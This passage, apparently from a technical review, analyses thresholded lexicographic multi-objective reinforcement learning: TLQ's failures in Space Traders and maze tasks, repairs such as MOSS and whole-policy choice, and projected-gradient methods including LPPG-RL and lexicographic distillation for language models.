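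Only part of the proof needs concavity, however. The bound that protects the more important objectives needs only smoothness. Concavity is needed to show that a point with zero gradient is a maximum, and to limit how many steps the agent takes to reach its first threshold, τ₁. That limit is D² / (2α(M₁ − τ₁)), where D is the starting distance from the maximum, α the step size and M₁ the maximum value. It grows to infinity as the threshold approaches M₁. If an objective is smooth but not concave, the agent can still avoid harmful steps, but it may get stuck at a point that is not a maximum.

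All of this assumes exact gradients and returns. Tercan and Prabhu's version of REINFORCE estimates both from a single episode and compares that episode's total reward with the threshold. In Space Traders, every successful trip has a success reward of 1, which meets the threshold of 0.88, so the agent then works on the time objective even if the policy usually fails. After a failed trip, the agent tries to improve success, but the success reward is 0, so every return in the gradient formula is also 0 and a plain gradient step doesn't change the policy.

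Averaging over many episodes would bring the test closer to SER. With a success rate of 0.9, the average over 100 trips has a standard error of 0.03. This is larger than the 0.02 gap between the success rate and the threshold, so the agent would need considerably larger batches. Tercan and Prabhu expect their algorithm to be sensitive to noisy gradients and suggest combining it with an actor-critic method.

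### Half-spaces and random subproblems

The algorithm in *LPPG-RL* returns to half-spaces. It looks for the direction d closest to the gradient of the least important objective, subject to

g_i·d ≥ −ε_i for every objective i

The tolerance ε_i is zero by default, so d must be within 90° of every gradient. The method works with continuous actions because the agent never has to list the actions.

With several constraints, projecting onto each half-space once may not give a direction that satisfies them all. Suppose the objectives have gradients g₁ = (1, 0, 0), g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and g₃ = (−1, −1, 1). Projecting g₃ onto the half-space for g₁ and then onto the one for g₂ gives (−0.48, −0.36, 1), which lowers objective 1 again. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm with Δ = 0 would return no direction here, even though (0, 0, 1) raises objective 3 and leaves objectives 1 and 2 unchanged to first order.

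*LPPG-RL* uses Dykstra's projection algorithm, which repeatedly projects onto each half-space in turn. It records what each projection removed and adds it back before the next projection onto the same half-space. In the example, this converges to (0, 0, 1), the closest direction that satisfies every constraint. The update formula in the main text leaves out part of the added amount, but the pseudocode in the appendix has the standard form. With only a few objectives, the method was up to 20 times faster than general-purpose solvers.

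The other addition is subproblem exploration. Before each update, the agent draws a number N at random from 1 to M, where M is the number of objectives. It considers only the N most important objectives and looks for the direction closest to g_N. If the only solution is zero, it reduces N by one and tries again. With three objectives, at least a third of the updates follow g₁. Subproblem exploration keeps the agent working on the important objectives when conflicts would otherwise stop training. An update with a small N can undo progress on less important objectives, which strict priority allows.

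### How large a safe step can be

Theorem 1 of *LPPG-RL* states that the method converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum. It assumes smooth objectives and a critic that learns faster than the policy. The policy's learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The theorem also limits the size of each step, which is hard to reconcile with the other conditions.

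The limit follows from smoothness. If J is L-smooth and has gradient g, then after a step of size α in direction d,

J(θ + αd) ≥ J(θ) + α g·d − (L/2) α² |d|²

The middle term on the right is the gain predicted by the slope. The last term is the most that curvature can take away. The gain is at least as large as the possible loss whenever

α ≤ 2 g·d / ( L |d|² )

When a less important gradient conflicts with g, the half-space projection puts d at 90° to g, so g·d = 0 and no positive step is guaranteed to be safe. Projecting onto a cone instead keeps g·d at or above |g| |d| sin Δ, so any step up to 2|g| sin Δ / (L|d|) is safe.

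For a two-dimensional example, let J₁ = −(x² + y²) and J₂ = x + y, and start at the point (1, 0). There J₁ is −1, its gradient is (−2, 0) and L is 2. The gradient of J₂ is (1, 1), which conflicts with the gradient of J₁ because it points away from the peak of J₁. The table shows the result of a step of size 0.1 in each of three directions.

| Direction | d | Largest safe step | Change in J₁ | Change in J₂ |
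|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space projection | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.010 | +0.100 |
| Projection onto a cone with Δ = 10° | (−0.141, 0.799) | 0.428 | +0.022 | +0.066 |
| g₁ plus the half-space projection | (−2, 1) | 0.8 | +0.350 | −0.100 |

With the half-space projection, every positive step α lowers J₁ by exactly α². If the threshold on J₁ were −1, the agent would miss it after a single step. The cone avoids this but gives up about a third of the gain on J₂. A cone with Δ = 2°, the angle Tercan and Prabhu used in their test on two functions, would allow a step of only 0.072.

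The last row follows an observation in *ORPG* (2026), which studies policy gradients for several rewards. If the agent adds the more important gradient g₁ to the half-space projection, the slope of J₁ in the combined direction is |g₁|². This is positive whenever g₁ is not zero, so a positive step is safe. In the example, however, J₂ falls, which is acceptable under strict priority but makes little sense if J₁ has already reached its threshold.

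The theorem in *LPPG-RL* thus requires a step size of zero whenever the update direction d is at 90° to the gradient g of a constraint with a curved objective, yet it also requires the learning rates to sum to infinity. Both conditions can hold only if such conflicts eventually stop, but conflicts are the reason for projecting. *LPPG-RL* notes that g·d is zero on the boundary, but treats this as a cause of stalled learning rather than as a limit on the step size. Subproblem exploration does not solve the problem, because the same conflict can occur for any N ≥ 2.

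Half-spaces may still work well in practice, because each step lowers a protected objective by at most (L/2) α² |d|², which is small when the step is small. If the squared learning rates have a finite sum and the directions have bounded length, the total loss is bounded. With L = 2, directions of length 1 and learning rates of 0.1/t, it is at most about 0.016. This bound assumes exact gradients and does not guarantee that the agent reaches an optimum.

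Theorem 2 of *LPPG-RL* gives a lower bound on the improvement from a single update:

J_i(π′) − J_i(π) ≥ α g_i·d / (1 − γ) − [ 2γ C_i / (1 − γ)² ] √(η/2)

Here π and π′ are the old and new policies, and η limits how far the update changes the action probabilities. C_i is the largest gain or loss, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and C_i = 0.1, the subtracted term is 140. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative. When g_i·d is zero, the bound can never guarantee an improvement. The proof also drops terms in α², which determine whether J_i rises or falls in that case.

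### Thresholds change the geometry

Projection also fails to enforce strict priority at the maximum of J₁. The gradient g₁ is zero there, so every direction d satisfies g₁·d ≥ 0, including directions that reduce J₁. In the example above, an agent at the peak (0, 0) would follow the gradient of J₂ and immediately reduce J₁. A cone does not help, because its safe step is proportional to |g₁|, which is zero at the peak.

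A threshold below the maximum avoids this. J₁ can still improve when it is at such a threshold, so its gradient is normally not zero. A cone around the gradient then allows a positive step. The cone method is therefore better suited to thresholded objectives than to strict priority, but the advantage shrinks as the threshold approaches the best achievable value.

The tolerance in *LPPG-RL* lets J_i fall by about αε_i in every update but doesn't limit the total fall, so it can't replace a threshold. With α = 0.01 and ε_i = 0.1, J_i may fall by 0.001 per update, or 10 over 10,000 updates. *LPPG-RL* criticises earlier methods for needing thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. The objection is fair if the designer wants strict priority and the threshold is only a training setting. But if the trader needs a success rate of 0.88, that number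 is part of the task, and removing it leads the agent to II.

### Projection in language-model training

Similar projections have appeared in the training of language models. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) combines several specialist models into one student. One specialist may be best at correct reasoning and another at concise answers. The student generates an answer, and the algorithm finds the most important objective on which the answer falls short. The specialist for that objective then supplies a correction to the student's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word).

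Before applying the correction, the algorithm compares it with those of the more important specialists. If it opposes one of them, the algorithm removes the opposing part with the half-space formula. Working with corrections instead of gradients with respect to the model's weights saves computation. The algorithm visits each specialist once, in order of priority. Jang and colleagues note that a single pass can leave conflicts, as in the three-dimensional example above, and they do not claim that the final model is lexicographically optimal.

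Correctness works like a threshold, so once an answer is correct, the algorithm moves on to the next objective. It tests each attempt separately, as Tercan and Prabhu's REINFORCE version does. For continuous scores such as conciseness, it instead checks whether an answer scores below the average of the student's other attempts at the same problem.

In tests on mathematics problems, a student with four specialists kept about 90% of their gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. Removing the projection reduced both gains. With two specialists, the student kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and acquired 46.9% of the gain in conciseness.

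## Experiments in a small random world: five value-based repairs

Policy searches avoid TLQ's mistake in Space Traders by adjusting the whole policy at once. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, instead derive a policy from estimated action values. Ding and colleagues tested whether five repairs would let a value-based method find DI, the fastest deterministic policy that succeeds on at least 88% of trips. The repairs were accumulating expected rewards, lowering the learning rate during training, redesigning the reward, using statistics from other episodes, and committing to a whole policy at the start of each episode.

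Each experiment consisted of 20 runs of 20,000 episodes. A run counted as a success if the policy the agent rated best at the end was the best deterministic policy under SER. The learning rate started at 0.01, and there was no discounting. The agent chose actions partly at random, and less so as training went on.

With only nine policies, anyone can work out the right answer by hand and trace a failure to its cause. A consistent failure in such a simple task shows that a method is unreliable. Success is weaker evidence, because a method that works 86% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, and a method that succeeds may fail if the environment changes slightly. Ding and colleagues therefore built variants of Space Traders to look for such failures. They say that these variants are not a sufficient benchmark and that the field needs larger test environments with random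 rewards and transitions. They note that randomness in existing environments is often limited to the starting state.

### Accumulated expected reward and a decaying learning rate

The baseline was TLQ with accumulated expected rewards. The success total at planet B is zero on every route, so with accurate estimates this agent settles on ID. In 20 runs with a constant learning rate, it ended with ID 13 times, II four times, IT twice and DI once.

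The spread comes from noise in the estimates. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, an estimate is roughly an average over the last 200 attempts. For an action that succeeds 90% of the time, this average has a standard deviation of 0.021, slightly more than the 0.02 gap between the value of the direct route home and the threshold. The estimate for that route should be below 0.88 about 17% of the time, in which case the trader plans the indirect return and ends with II. The teleporter's estimate should be above 0.88 about 12% of the time, which leads to IT. In 20 runs, that would give about three cases of II and two of IT, close to the observed counts.

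DI requires more luck because the estimate for returning directly after a direct outward flight has to fall below the threshold and stay there while the trader relearns the value of the outward flight. That value starts near 0.81, the success rate of DD, and the trader needs about 150 direct flights followed by indirect returns to raise it to 0.88.

Ding and colleagues then lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.01 to zero, so that later episodes changed the estimates less. In the run they plotted, the preferred policy stopped changing after about 15,000 episodes. All 20 runs ended with ID. The decaying rate removed the instability and the occasional lucky success that came with it. They used this rate for their main tests of the other repairs, so that noise would not obscure whether each one corrected the local choice at planet B.

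### A redesigned reward

A designer usually cannot change how an environment behaves but can change its rewards. Ding and colleagues gave the trader a success reward of −1 for any failure, where it had previously received 0. A trip that gets home still earns 1. A required success rate of 0.88 then corresponds to an average reward of

0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76

The accumulated expected reward now reflects risk. A direct outward flight fails a tenth of the time, so it adds −0.1 to the total. At planet B, the direct return has an average success reward of 0.8, and the trader rejects it because the projected total of 0.7 is below 0.76. The indirect return gives −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, which passes. After an indirect outward flight, the total is 0, and the direct return passes with 0.8. The trader at planet A is therefore effectively comparing DI with ID, and DI is faster. The agent found DI in all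 20 runs.

The projected totals differ from the true averages because the trader adds the full value of the return leg, although some trips never get that far. DI's projected total is 0.9, but its true average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. This error is harmless at a threshold of 0.88 but harmful at some others.

Suppose the trader needs a success rate of only 0.82, which corresponds to 0.64 on the new scale. The best policy is TI, with a mean time of 8.5. After teleporting out, the trader projects −0.15 + 0.8 = 0.65 for the direct return, so it accepts that route and prefers it to the slower indirect one. But TD succeeds on only 76.5% of trips, so the trader rejects the teleporter at planet A. It rejects the direct outward route for the same reason and ends up with IT, which takes 12 units of time. The redesigned reward can therefore fail even in the original two-state environment.

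Ding and colleagues showed another weakness by adding a state, C, to the direct outward route. The failure and its −1 now come after the step on which the trader chooses the route. A trader that reaches planet B by the direct route again has an accumulated success reward of zero. All 20 runs ended with ID, although DI was still the best policy.

A designer who knew the risk of each route could penalize the trader for it as soon as the trader chose a route. But the designer would need the transition probabilities, which Q-learning is supposed to do without. Ding and colleagues conclude that in some environments a suitable reward may be difficult or impossible to design.

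### Statistics from other episodes

The trader at planet B lacks information about the trips that ended before they got there. Ding and colleagues designed an algorithm called Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS) to supply it. For each state *s*, the agent records:

- p, the fraction of all episodes that visit *s*
- P, the average reward accumulated by the time the agent reaches *s*
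- E_s, the average return of the episodes that visit *s*

It also records E, the average return over all episodes. From these it can work out the average return of the episodes that miss *s*:

E_miss = (E − p E_s) / (1 − p)

Before applying the thresholds, the agent estimates what the average return over all episodes would be if it chose action *a* whenever it reached *s*:

U(a) = p [ P + Q(s, a) ] + (1 − p) E_miss

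If every episode visits *s*, as at the starting state, U(a) is simply P + Q(s, a).

Suppose the trader always takes the direct route out. It reaches planet B on 90% of trips, with an accumulated reward of (0, −6). The other 10% end with (0, −1). At planet B, the formula gives:

| Return route | Calculation | U |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0.9 × [(0, −6) + (1, −10)] + 0.1 × (0, −1) | (0.9, −14.5) |
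| Direct | 0.9 × [(0, −6) + (0.9, −7.9)] + 0.1 × (0, −1) | (0.81, −12.61) |
| Teleport | 0.9 × [(0, −6) + (0.85, 0)] + 0.1 × (0, −1) | (0.765, −5.5) |

These are the true average returns of DI, DD and DT. Only the indirect return reaches 0.88, so the trader makes the right choice. The method also adds little overhead, only a few numbers per state. With a decaying learning rate, MOSS found DI in all 20 runs.

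Ding and colleagues then swapped the time rewards of the two legs. The success rates stay the same, but ID now takes 15.5 units of time and DI takes 18.7, so ID is the best policy. MOSS still ended with DI in all 20 runs.

They blame exploration. A trader that follows ID always reaches planet B, so p should be 1 and the direct return should pass with 0.9. But MOSS calculates p from all episodes, including those in which the trader tried a risky outward route while exploring. The direct return passes only if 0.9p is at least 0.88, which requires p to be at least 0.978. Suppose the trader explores on a fifth of its outward trips, half of them direct and half by teleporter. Then p is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.975, and the trader rejects the direct return.

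The same bias helps in the original environment. Exploration makes the trader favour the indirect return, and the best outward route to combine with it is the direct one. The trader ends up with DI in both environments, but DI is correct only in the original, so the 20 successes there are weak evidence that MOSS can weigh risks correctly.

One possible remedy is to collect the statistics only while the agent follows its current best policy. These experiments began in Ding's (2022) honours thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, which tested a two-phase version of MOSS that separates learning from gathering statistics. Ding and colleagues report that this version did not solve the problem, and they left it out of their later paper.

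Even with perfect statistics, an agent that reconsiders one decision at a time can get stuck. Suppose the trader follows DI in the environment with swapped times. Changing only the return leg to direct lowers its success rate to 0.81, and changing only the outward leg to indirect gives II, which takes 22 units. Neither change is an improvement, so the agent stays with DI. To reach ID, it has to change both legs together. In the original environment, it could get stuck at ID in the same way.

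### Committing to a whole policy

Ding and colleagues' last repair removes the decision at planet B. The trader chooses one of the nine policies before leaving planet A and follows it for the whole episode. They call these choices policy-options, after "options" in reinforcement learning, which are sequences of actions that an agent commits to in advance.

The agent learns the average return of each policy from the start and applies the thresholds to those averages, as SER requires. With a decaying learning rate, it found the best policy in 20 of 20 runs in the original environment, 19 of 20 with the times swapped and 20 of 20 with the extra state. In the one failed run it chose DI instead of ID, probably because ID's estimated success rate was below 0.88 when the learning rate became too small to correct it.

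Ding describes the method as guaranteed to converge to the best SER policy. Such a guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every policy and the learning rate to fall slowly enough, so a run of limited length may still fail.

The drawback is again the number of deterministic policies, which is |A|^|S| for |A| actions in each of |S| states. A grid of 25 cells with four moves in each has 4²⁵ policies, or about 10¹⁵. Ding and colleagues point out that the task could be treated as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of choices and learns how much reward each one gives. Specialised bandit algorithms could then learn more efficiently, but each policy would still be a separate choice.

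Methods that discover useful options automatically might reduce the number. Ding and colleagues also suggest letting the agent switch options only in states where the next transition is certain. This could help in environments with little randomness, but not in Space Traders, where both states have risky routes.

K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024, still makes choices step by step, but it bases each one on everything that has happened so far in the episode. It learns estimates called K-values alongside the Q-values. Ding and colleagues report that it finds the best SER policy on most runs in the environments, including Space Traders, that Vamplew and colleagues used to expose the problem.

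K-learning avoids listing every policy, but it needs too much memory to be practical in large environments. Its table grows exponentially with the number of states, because the agent needs separate entries for different histories that lead to the same place. On a grid with four possible moves, there are about 10¹² sequences of 20 moves.

### Isolating the noise

Whole-policy choice also isolates the damage done by noise. The agent makes no local decisions and the policies do not change, so any remaining errors must come from inaccurate estimates. Ding and colleagues repeated the experiments with the learning rate fixed at 0.01. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best policy at each setting.

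| Repair | Environment | Best policy | Decaying rate | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated expected reward | Original | DI | 0 | 1 |
| Redesigned reward | Original | DI | 20 | 10 |
| Redesigned reward | Extra state | DI | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | DI | 20 | 15 |
| MOSS | Times swapped | ID | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-policy choice | Original | DI | 20 | 14 |
| Whole-policy choice | Times swapped | ID | 19 | 13 |
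| Whole-policy choice | Extra state | DI | 20 | 10 |

For whole-policy choice, using a fixed learning rate reduced the number of successful runs from 59 to 37 out of 60. Of the 23 failures, nine ended with a policy that met the threshold but was slower than necessary. The other 14 ended with IT or TI, which succeed on only 85% of trips.

A little bad luck can cause such an error. If the estimate for DI is exactly 0.9, three failures in a row lower it to 0.873, and the agent no longer considers DI acceptable. If the estimate for TI is exactly 0.85, 23 successes in a row raise it above 0.88. TI then looks like the best policy because it is faster than DI. In one run, Ding and colleagues saw the agent briefly prefer DD, whose true success rate is only 0.81, after a series of unlikely successes.

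The size of the effect is also about what would be expected from chance. DI's estimate should be at or above the threshold about 83% of the time, and the estimates for IT and TI should each be below it about 88% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 64% chance that the agent prefers DI at any given moment, or about 13 runs in 20. The same calculation applies to the two variants because their success rates are the same. It gives about 38 successes in 60 runs, compared with the observed 37.

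A smaller or decaying learning rate helps, but longer training at an unchanged rate would not, since the estimates would keep fluctuating by the same amount. A simple average of all the returns from each policy would also help, and it is appropriate here because a fixed policy's true average return never changes. If the agent divided 20,000 episodes evenly among the nine policies, it would try each one about 2,200 times, and the standard error of DI's success rate would be about 0.006. That is less than a third of the distance between the success rate and the threshold.

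A step-by-step learner cannot rely on simple averages in the same way. The value of an outward route depends on what the agent does at planet B, so old returns become misleading when that choice changes. If the learning rate falls too early, the learner could keep estimates from a policy the agent no longer follows.

### Interference without randomness

Changing choices can also cause value function interference, in which an average return hides the utility of the individual outcomes. In Space Traders, suppose the trader takes the direct route out and alternates evenly between the direct and indirect routes home. The estimated success rate for the outward flight approaches 0.855, the average of DD's 0.81 and DI's 0.9. The trader then rejects the flight, although it would meet the threshold if the trader always returned by the indirect route.

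Vamplew and colleagues, who identified this effect, also produced it in an environment with no randomness. They kept the utility and rewards of their earlier example but replaced the chance event with a second decision. The agent first chooses whether to take a final reward with a utility of 7 or go on to the second decision, where it can receive either (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1). Both of these have a utility of 9, so going on is always better.

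An agent that breaks the tie at random, however, learns a mixture of the two rewards, and an even mixture has a utility of only 5, as before. The agent makes the right first choice only if one reward accounts for more than about 85% of the mixture. Intermediate learning rates caused the most errors because they tended to leave the estimate midway between the two rewards. With a low rate, the estimate could stay near one reward, and with a high rate it jumped from one to the other.

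A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always taking the first action on the list, prevented many of these errors. It reduced the number of wrong final policies by 1,493, almost 30% of all trials, across all the learning rates and levels of exploration that Vamplew and colleagues tried. With some of these settings, most or all trials still failed. Vamplew and colleagues also removed the tie by lowering the first reward of one tied action by 0.0001. Almost every trial then ended with the best policy, even with random tie-breaking.

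### Errors that all point the same way

The noise in Space Traders can push an estimate up or down, but Q-learning with a neural network tends to overestimate. The update uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is often the one with the largest positive error. In ordinary Q-learning this may do no harm, because overestimating every action by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. With a threshold, the same overestimate can lift an unacceptable action above the threshold.

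Vamplew and colleagues measured this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten policies, each offering a different compromise between time and treasure. They gave the agent the true returns with errors added and let it choose a policy, without any learning. They repeated this 1,000 times for each way of scoring the returns, with random thresholds or weights.

When every estimate was too high by the same amount, an agent using a weighted sum never made a mistake. An agent using thresholds made many mistakes even when the overestimate was small, and was almost always wrong when it was larger. In one example, the threshold required a time reward of at least −13, and a policy worth 18.5 in treasure missed it with a time reward of −14. Adding 2.5 to every estimate raised the policy's estimated time reward to −11.5 and moved it from eighth place to first.

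Vamplew and colleagues also tested overestimates that differed between policies. These caused errors for the weighted sum too, but thresholds still led to more frequent and more serious mistakes.

A designer could compensate by setting the threshold higher than the required level. This works only if the best policy exceeds the requirement by more than the added margin. In Space Traders, DI's success rate is 0.9, so any margin above 0.02 would exclude it and leave the trader with II.

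## Maze and tree experiments: changed update rules and projected gradients

In Space Traders, TLQ's main difficulty comes from random outcomes. Tercan and Prabhu found that TLQ can also fail in a maze where the result of every move is certain. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles.

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Free | Goal | Free |
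| Middle row | Bad | Bad | Free |
| Bottom row | Free | Start | Free |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it hits the outer wall. Entering the goal gives a reward of R on the first objective and ends the episode. Entering a bad tile gives −5 on the second objective. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, while the safe route takes four moves around the right side. A designer who doesn't mind a short delay would want the safe route.

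### Endpoint, path and terminating objectives

Tercan and Prabhu sort objectives by where their rewards occur and whether they encourage the agent to end the episode. An endpoint objective gives rewards only in the states that end an episode, while a path objective also gives them in other states. A terminating objective gives a lower return to an episode that never ends than to one that does. Tercan (2022), in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*, adds that an endpoint objective is terminating if its rewards are positive and non-terminating if they are negative. For example, a penalty for crashing is non-terminating because a car can avoid it by never ending its journey.

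| First objective | Second objective | Result with TLQ |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked in Deep Sea Treasure |
| Endpoint, non-terminating | Various | Worked in Li and Czarnecki's driving task |
| Path | Any | Fails because TLQ ignores past reward |
| Endpoint, terminating | Non-terminating | Fails in the maze |

The two successes are case studies, so they do not show that TLQ always works for those combinations. Deep Sea Treasure also fits the third row if the time limit comes first. When the treasure comes first, the time penalty pushes the submarine to finish, which may be why earlier experiments did not reveal the fault seen in the maze.

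The last combination is common in control tasks, where a machine has to reach a target and the designer also cares about the route. Tercan and Prabhu state that TLQ does not work in this case in general, but their examples show only that it can fail in some of these tasks.

### Why a single threshold fails

The original TLQ stores clipped values. With discounting, only a move into the goal can reach the threshold. Every earlier move has a lower value, so the agent follows the first objective alone and takes the direct route. Without discounting, every move has the same value on the first objective because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards, so the agent has no reason to finish.

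Storing unclipped values doesn't solve the problem. Suppose R is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At the start, moving up is worth 0.9 on the first objective, and moving right, towards the safe route, is worth 0.729. Moving down hits the wall and wastes one move, so it is worth 0.81.

| Threshold | Acceptable first moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.81 | Up | The agent crosses the bad tile and reaches the goal |
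| Above 0.729, up to 0.81 | Up and down | The agent bumps the wall forever |
| 0.729 or below | All four | The agent has no reason to prefer right to left or down |

Tercan says that a low threshold creates a region around the goal in which every state is acceptable. Once inside, the agent has no reason to continue to the goal. In the top right corner, moving left into the goal is worth 1, but bumping the wall is still worth 0.9 because the agent could move left on the next step. The threshold would have to be above 0.9 to force the agent to finish, but at most 0.729 to let it start on the safe route. A designer could set higher thresholds closer to the goal, but this would take considerable effort and lose the simplicity that makes thresholds attractive.

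The agent may still reach the goal by luck. If the threshold is low and the agent chooses at random among the moves that avoid bad tiles, it wanders until it enters the goal, which takes 46 moves on average. If it instead breaks ties by a fixed rule, it may never reach it.

### Why a single slack fails

A slack of δ leads to a similar conflict. For the agent to finish, it must reject bumping the wall in the top right corner:

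γR < R − δ, so δ < R(1 − γ)

For the agent to take the safe route, it must accept moving right at the start:

γ³R ≥ γR − δ, so δ ≥ Rγ(1 − γ²)

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the slack would have to be below 0.1 and at least 0.171. In general, both conditions can hold only if

γ(1 − γ²) < 1 − γ

Dividing by 1 − γ gives γ² + γ < 1, which requires the discount factor γ to be below about 0.62. Designers usually set it close to 1. At 0.6, a reward that arrives on the tenth move is worth about 1% of its full value.

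Even a low discount factor doesn't guarantee success. If γ is 0.5, a slack of 0.4 meets both conditions. But at the start, the best move is worth 0.5 and bumping the wall is worth 0.25, so bumping is also within the slack. It avoids the bad tiles as well as moving right does, so the agent may never leave the start.

Changing the reward doesn't help either. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 unless it enters the goal, and there is no discounting. The detour takes two extra moves and bumping the wall wastes one, so any slack that allows the detour also allows bumping. The agent can then bump the wall again and again, because only one wasted move counts against the slack at each decision. A slack set as a percentage of the best value has the same flaw.

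### Detours early and late in an episode

Tercan and Prabhu found another problem in a longer maze, where four rows of bad tiles lie between the start and the goal. Two rows have a penalty of −5 and two have −4. Avoiding any one row takes two extra moves. A natural compromise is to avoid the −5 tiles and cross the −4 tiles.

The table shows the values on the first objective when the agent reaches each row, with R at 1 and γ at 0.9.

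| Row of bad tiles | Penalty | Value of going straight | Value of the detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5 | 0.387 | 0.314 | 0.074 |
| Second | −4 | 0.478 | 0.387 | 0.091 |
| Third | −4 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 |
| Fourth | −5 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.171 |

The agent needs a threshold of at most 0.314 to accept the first detour, but it then accepts the other three as well. With a slack instead, the agent needs at least 0.171 to accept the last detour, which is also enough for it to accept the first three. With a percentage slack, the agent accepts either all four detours or none, because each keeps 81% of the value of going straight.

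This can happen even if the second objective pushes the agent to finish. The gaps in both −5 rows are on the right, so the compromise takes 12 moves, compared with ten for the direct route. An agent that minimised its total penalty with a limit of 12 moves for the whole trip would choose the compromise. TLQ instead applies its threshold to the future reward from each cell.

### Learning from the agent's actual next action

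Tercan and Prabhu tried three changes to TLQ. They traced the agent's failure to reach the goal to overly optimistic updates. In the top right corner, bumping the wall is worth 0.9 only if the agent then moves left. If the agent keeps bumping the wall, it never receives the reward, but Q-learning still uses the value of moving left in its update.

The first change, TL-SARSA, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If the agent keeps bumping the wall, its estimate of the value of bumping keeps falling. Once the estimate is below the threshold, the agent moves left instead. But if it bumps the wall while exploring and then moves left, bumping is worth 0.9 again, so the estimate can rise above the threshold and the agent can return to bumping.

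In Tercan and Prabhu's experiments, the policy oscillated constantly. They point out that SARSA's usual convergence proof requires the agent to eventually always choose the highest-valued action. A threshold, by design, lets the agent choose an action with a lower value on the first objective. Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers SARSA, but only with a very small slack.

### Returning to the first objective

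The second change, cyclic action selection, gives the second objective a threshold or slack of its own. For two objectives, it works as follows:

1. Keep the actions that are acceptable on the first objective. If only one remains, take it.
2. Of these, keep the actions that are acceptable on the second objective. If only one remains, take it.
3. Otherwise, choose the remaining action with the highest value on the first objective.

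In the top right corner, moving left and bumping the wall are equally good at avoiding bad tiles, so the agent returns to the first objective and moves left. This rule extends the tie-break that Vamplew and colleagues added to TLQ by including actions that are only nearly tied.

However, the two settings interact in a complicated way, and Tercan and Prabhu found that success was highly sensitive to both. The designer may have to search for a combination that works, and must also set a limit on an objective intended to be unlimited.

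Another problem in the small maze is that cyclic selection, with accurate estimates, gets the agent out of the corner but not away from the start. At the start, bumping the wall is worth 0.81 on the first objective and moving right is worth 0.729, and both actions avoid the bad tiles. Bumping is therefore acceptable whenever moving right is, and the last step of cyclic selection ranks bumping higher.

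### Informed targets

The third change, informed targets, bases each update on the action that the agent would choose next if it followed its policy. For the first of two objectives, the update is

Q₁(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q₁(s, a) + α [ r₁ + γ Q₁(s′, b*) ]

Here b* is the action with the highest Q₂ among those acceptable on the first objective in the next state. Unlike TL-SARSA, this rule does not use actions that the agent takes only to explore.

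The estimates now account for the delay caused by the safe route. Moving right from the start and following the safe route has a value of 0.729, which passes the threshold of 0.7, but bumping the wall once before taking the same route lowers the value to 0.656, which fails.

The rule can still cycle. In the top right corner, bumping the wall and then moving left is worth 0.9, so bumping passes the threshold. It ties with moving left on the second objective. If the agent breaks the tie by bumping, the next update multiplies bumping's own value by 0.9, and further updates keep lowering it until it falls below 0.7. The agent then prefers to move left, the update target for bumping returns to 0.9, and the cycle repeats.

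Tercan and Prabhu add a buffer to stop these cycles from changing the policy. The update rule accepts actions with values slightly below the threshold, but the agent still uses the original threshold when it acts. With a buffer of 0.03, the estimated value of bumping oscillates around 0.67 instead of 0.7. If the learning rate is low enough, the estimate stays below 0.7 and the agent keeps moving left.

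Informed targets can therefore fix the failure to reach the goal, but whether the final policy is optimal depends on the initial estimates. The method covers only two objectives, and Tercan and Prabhu say it is not straightforward to extend. Neither informed targets nor cyclic selection solves the problem of early and late detours. Tercan and Prabhu give no success rates for any of the three changes.

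### Projected gradients in the maze

Tercan and Prabhu also tested their version of REINFORCE, which projects the gradient of one objective to protect the more important ones. They used a neural network with 128 hidden units to choose the moves. They picked settings that kept its choices fairly random, because the agent does not start learning a less important objective until it has learned the more important ones.

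Each maze experiment consisted of ten runs, each with a different random seed. A run counted as successful if its final policy succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes.

| | Path objective first | Endpoint objective first |
|---|---|---|
| First objective | Avoid bad tiles, with +1 at the goal | Reach the goal |
| Second objective | Finish quickly | Avoid bad tiles |
| Grid | 4 × 5 | 3 × 5 |
| Successful seeds | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

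In the first experiment, the agent could reach the goal in five moves by crossing a bad tile or in 11 by taking a safe route. In a successful run that Tercan and Prabhu plotted, the agent first learned to avoid the bad tiles, which slowed it down, and then became faster.

In the second experiment, the safe route took nine moves. In one successful run described in the appendix, the agent reached the goal often at first, then less often as it learned to avoid bad tiles. Tercan and Prabhu think the agent was trying policies that avoided penalties by doing nothing. It later improved on both objectives together.

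The method solved both kinds of task in these runs, but ten seeds are too few to estimate its reliability precisely. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%, and four out of ten with a rate of about 12% to 74%. The endpoint runs lasted 4,000 episodes, while the plot for the path objective in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, covers 20,000. Shorter training may partly explain the endpoint runs' lower success rate.

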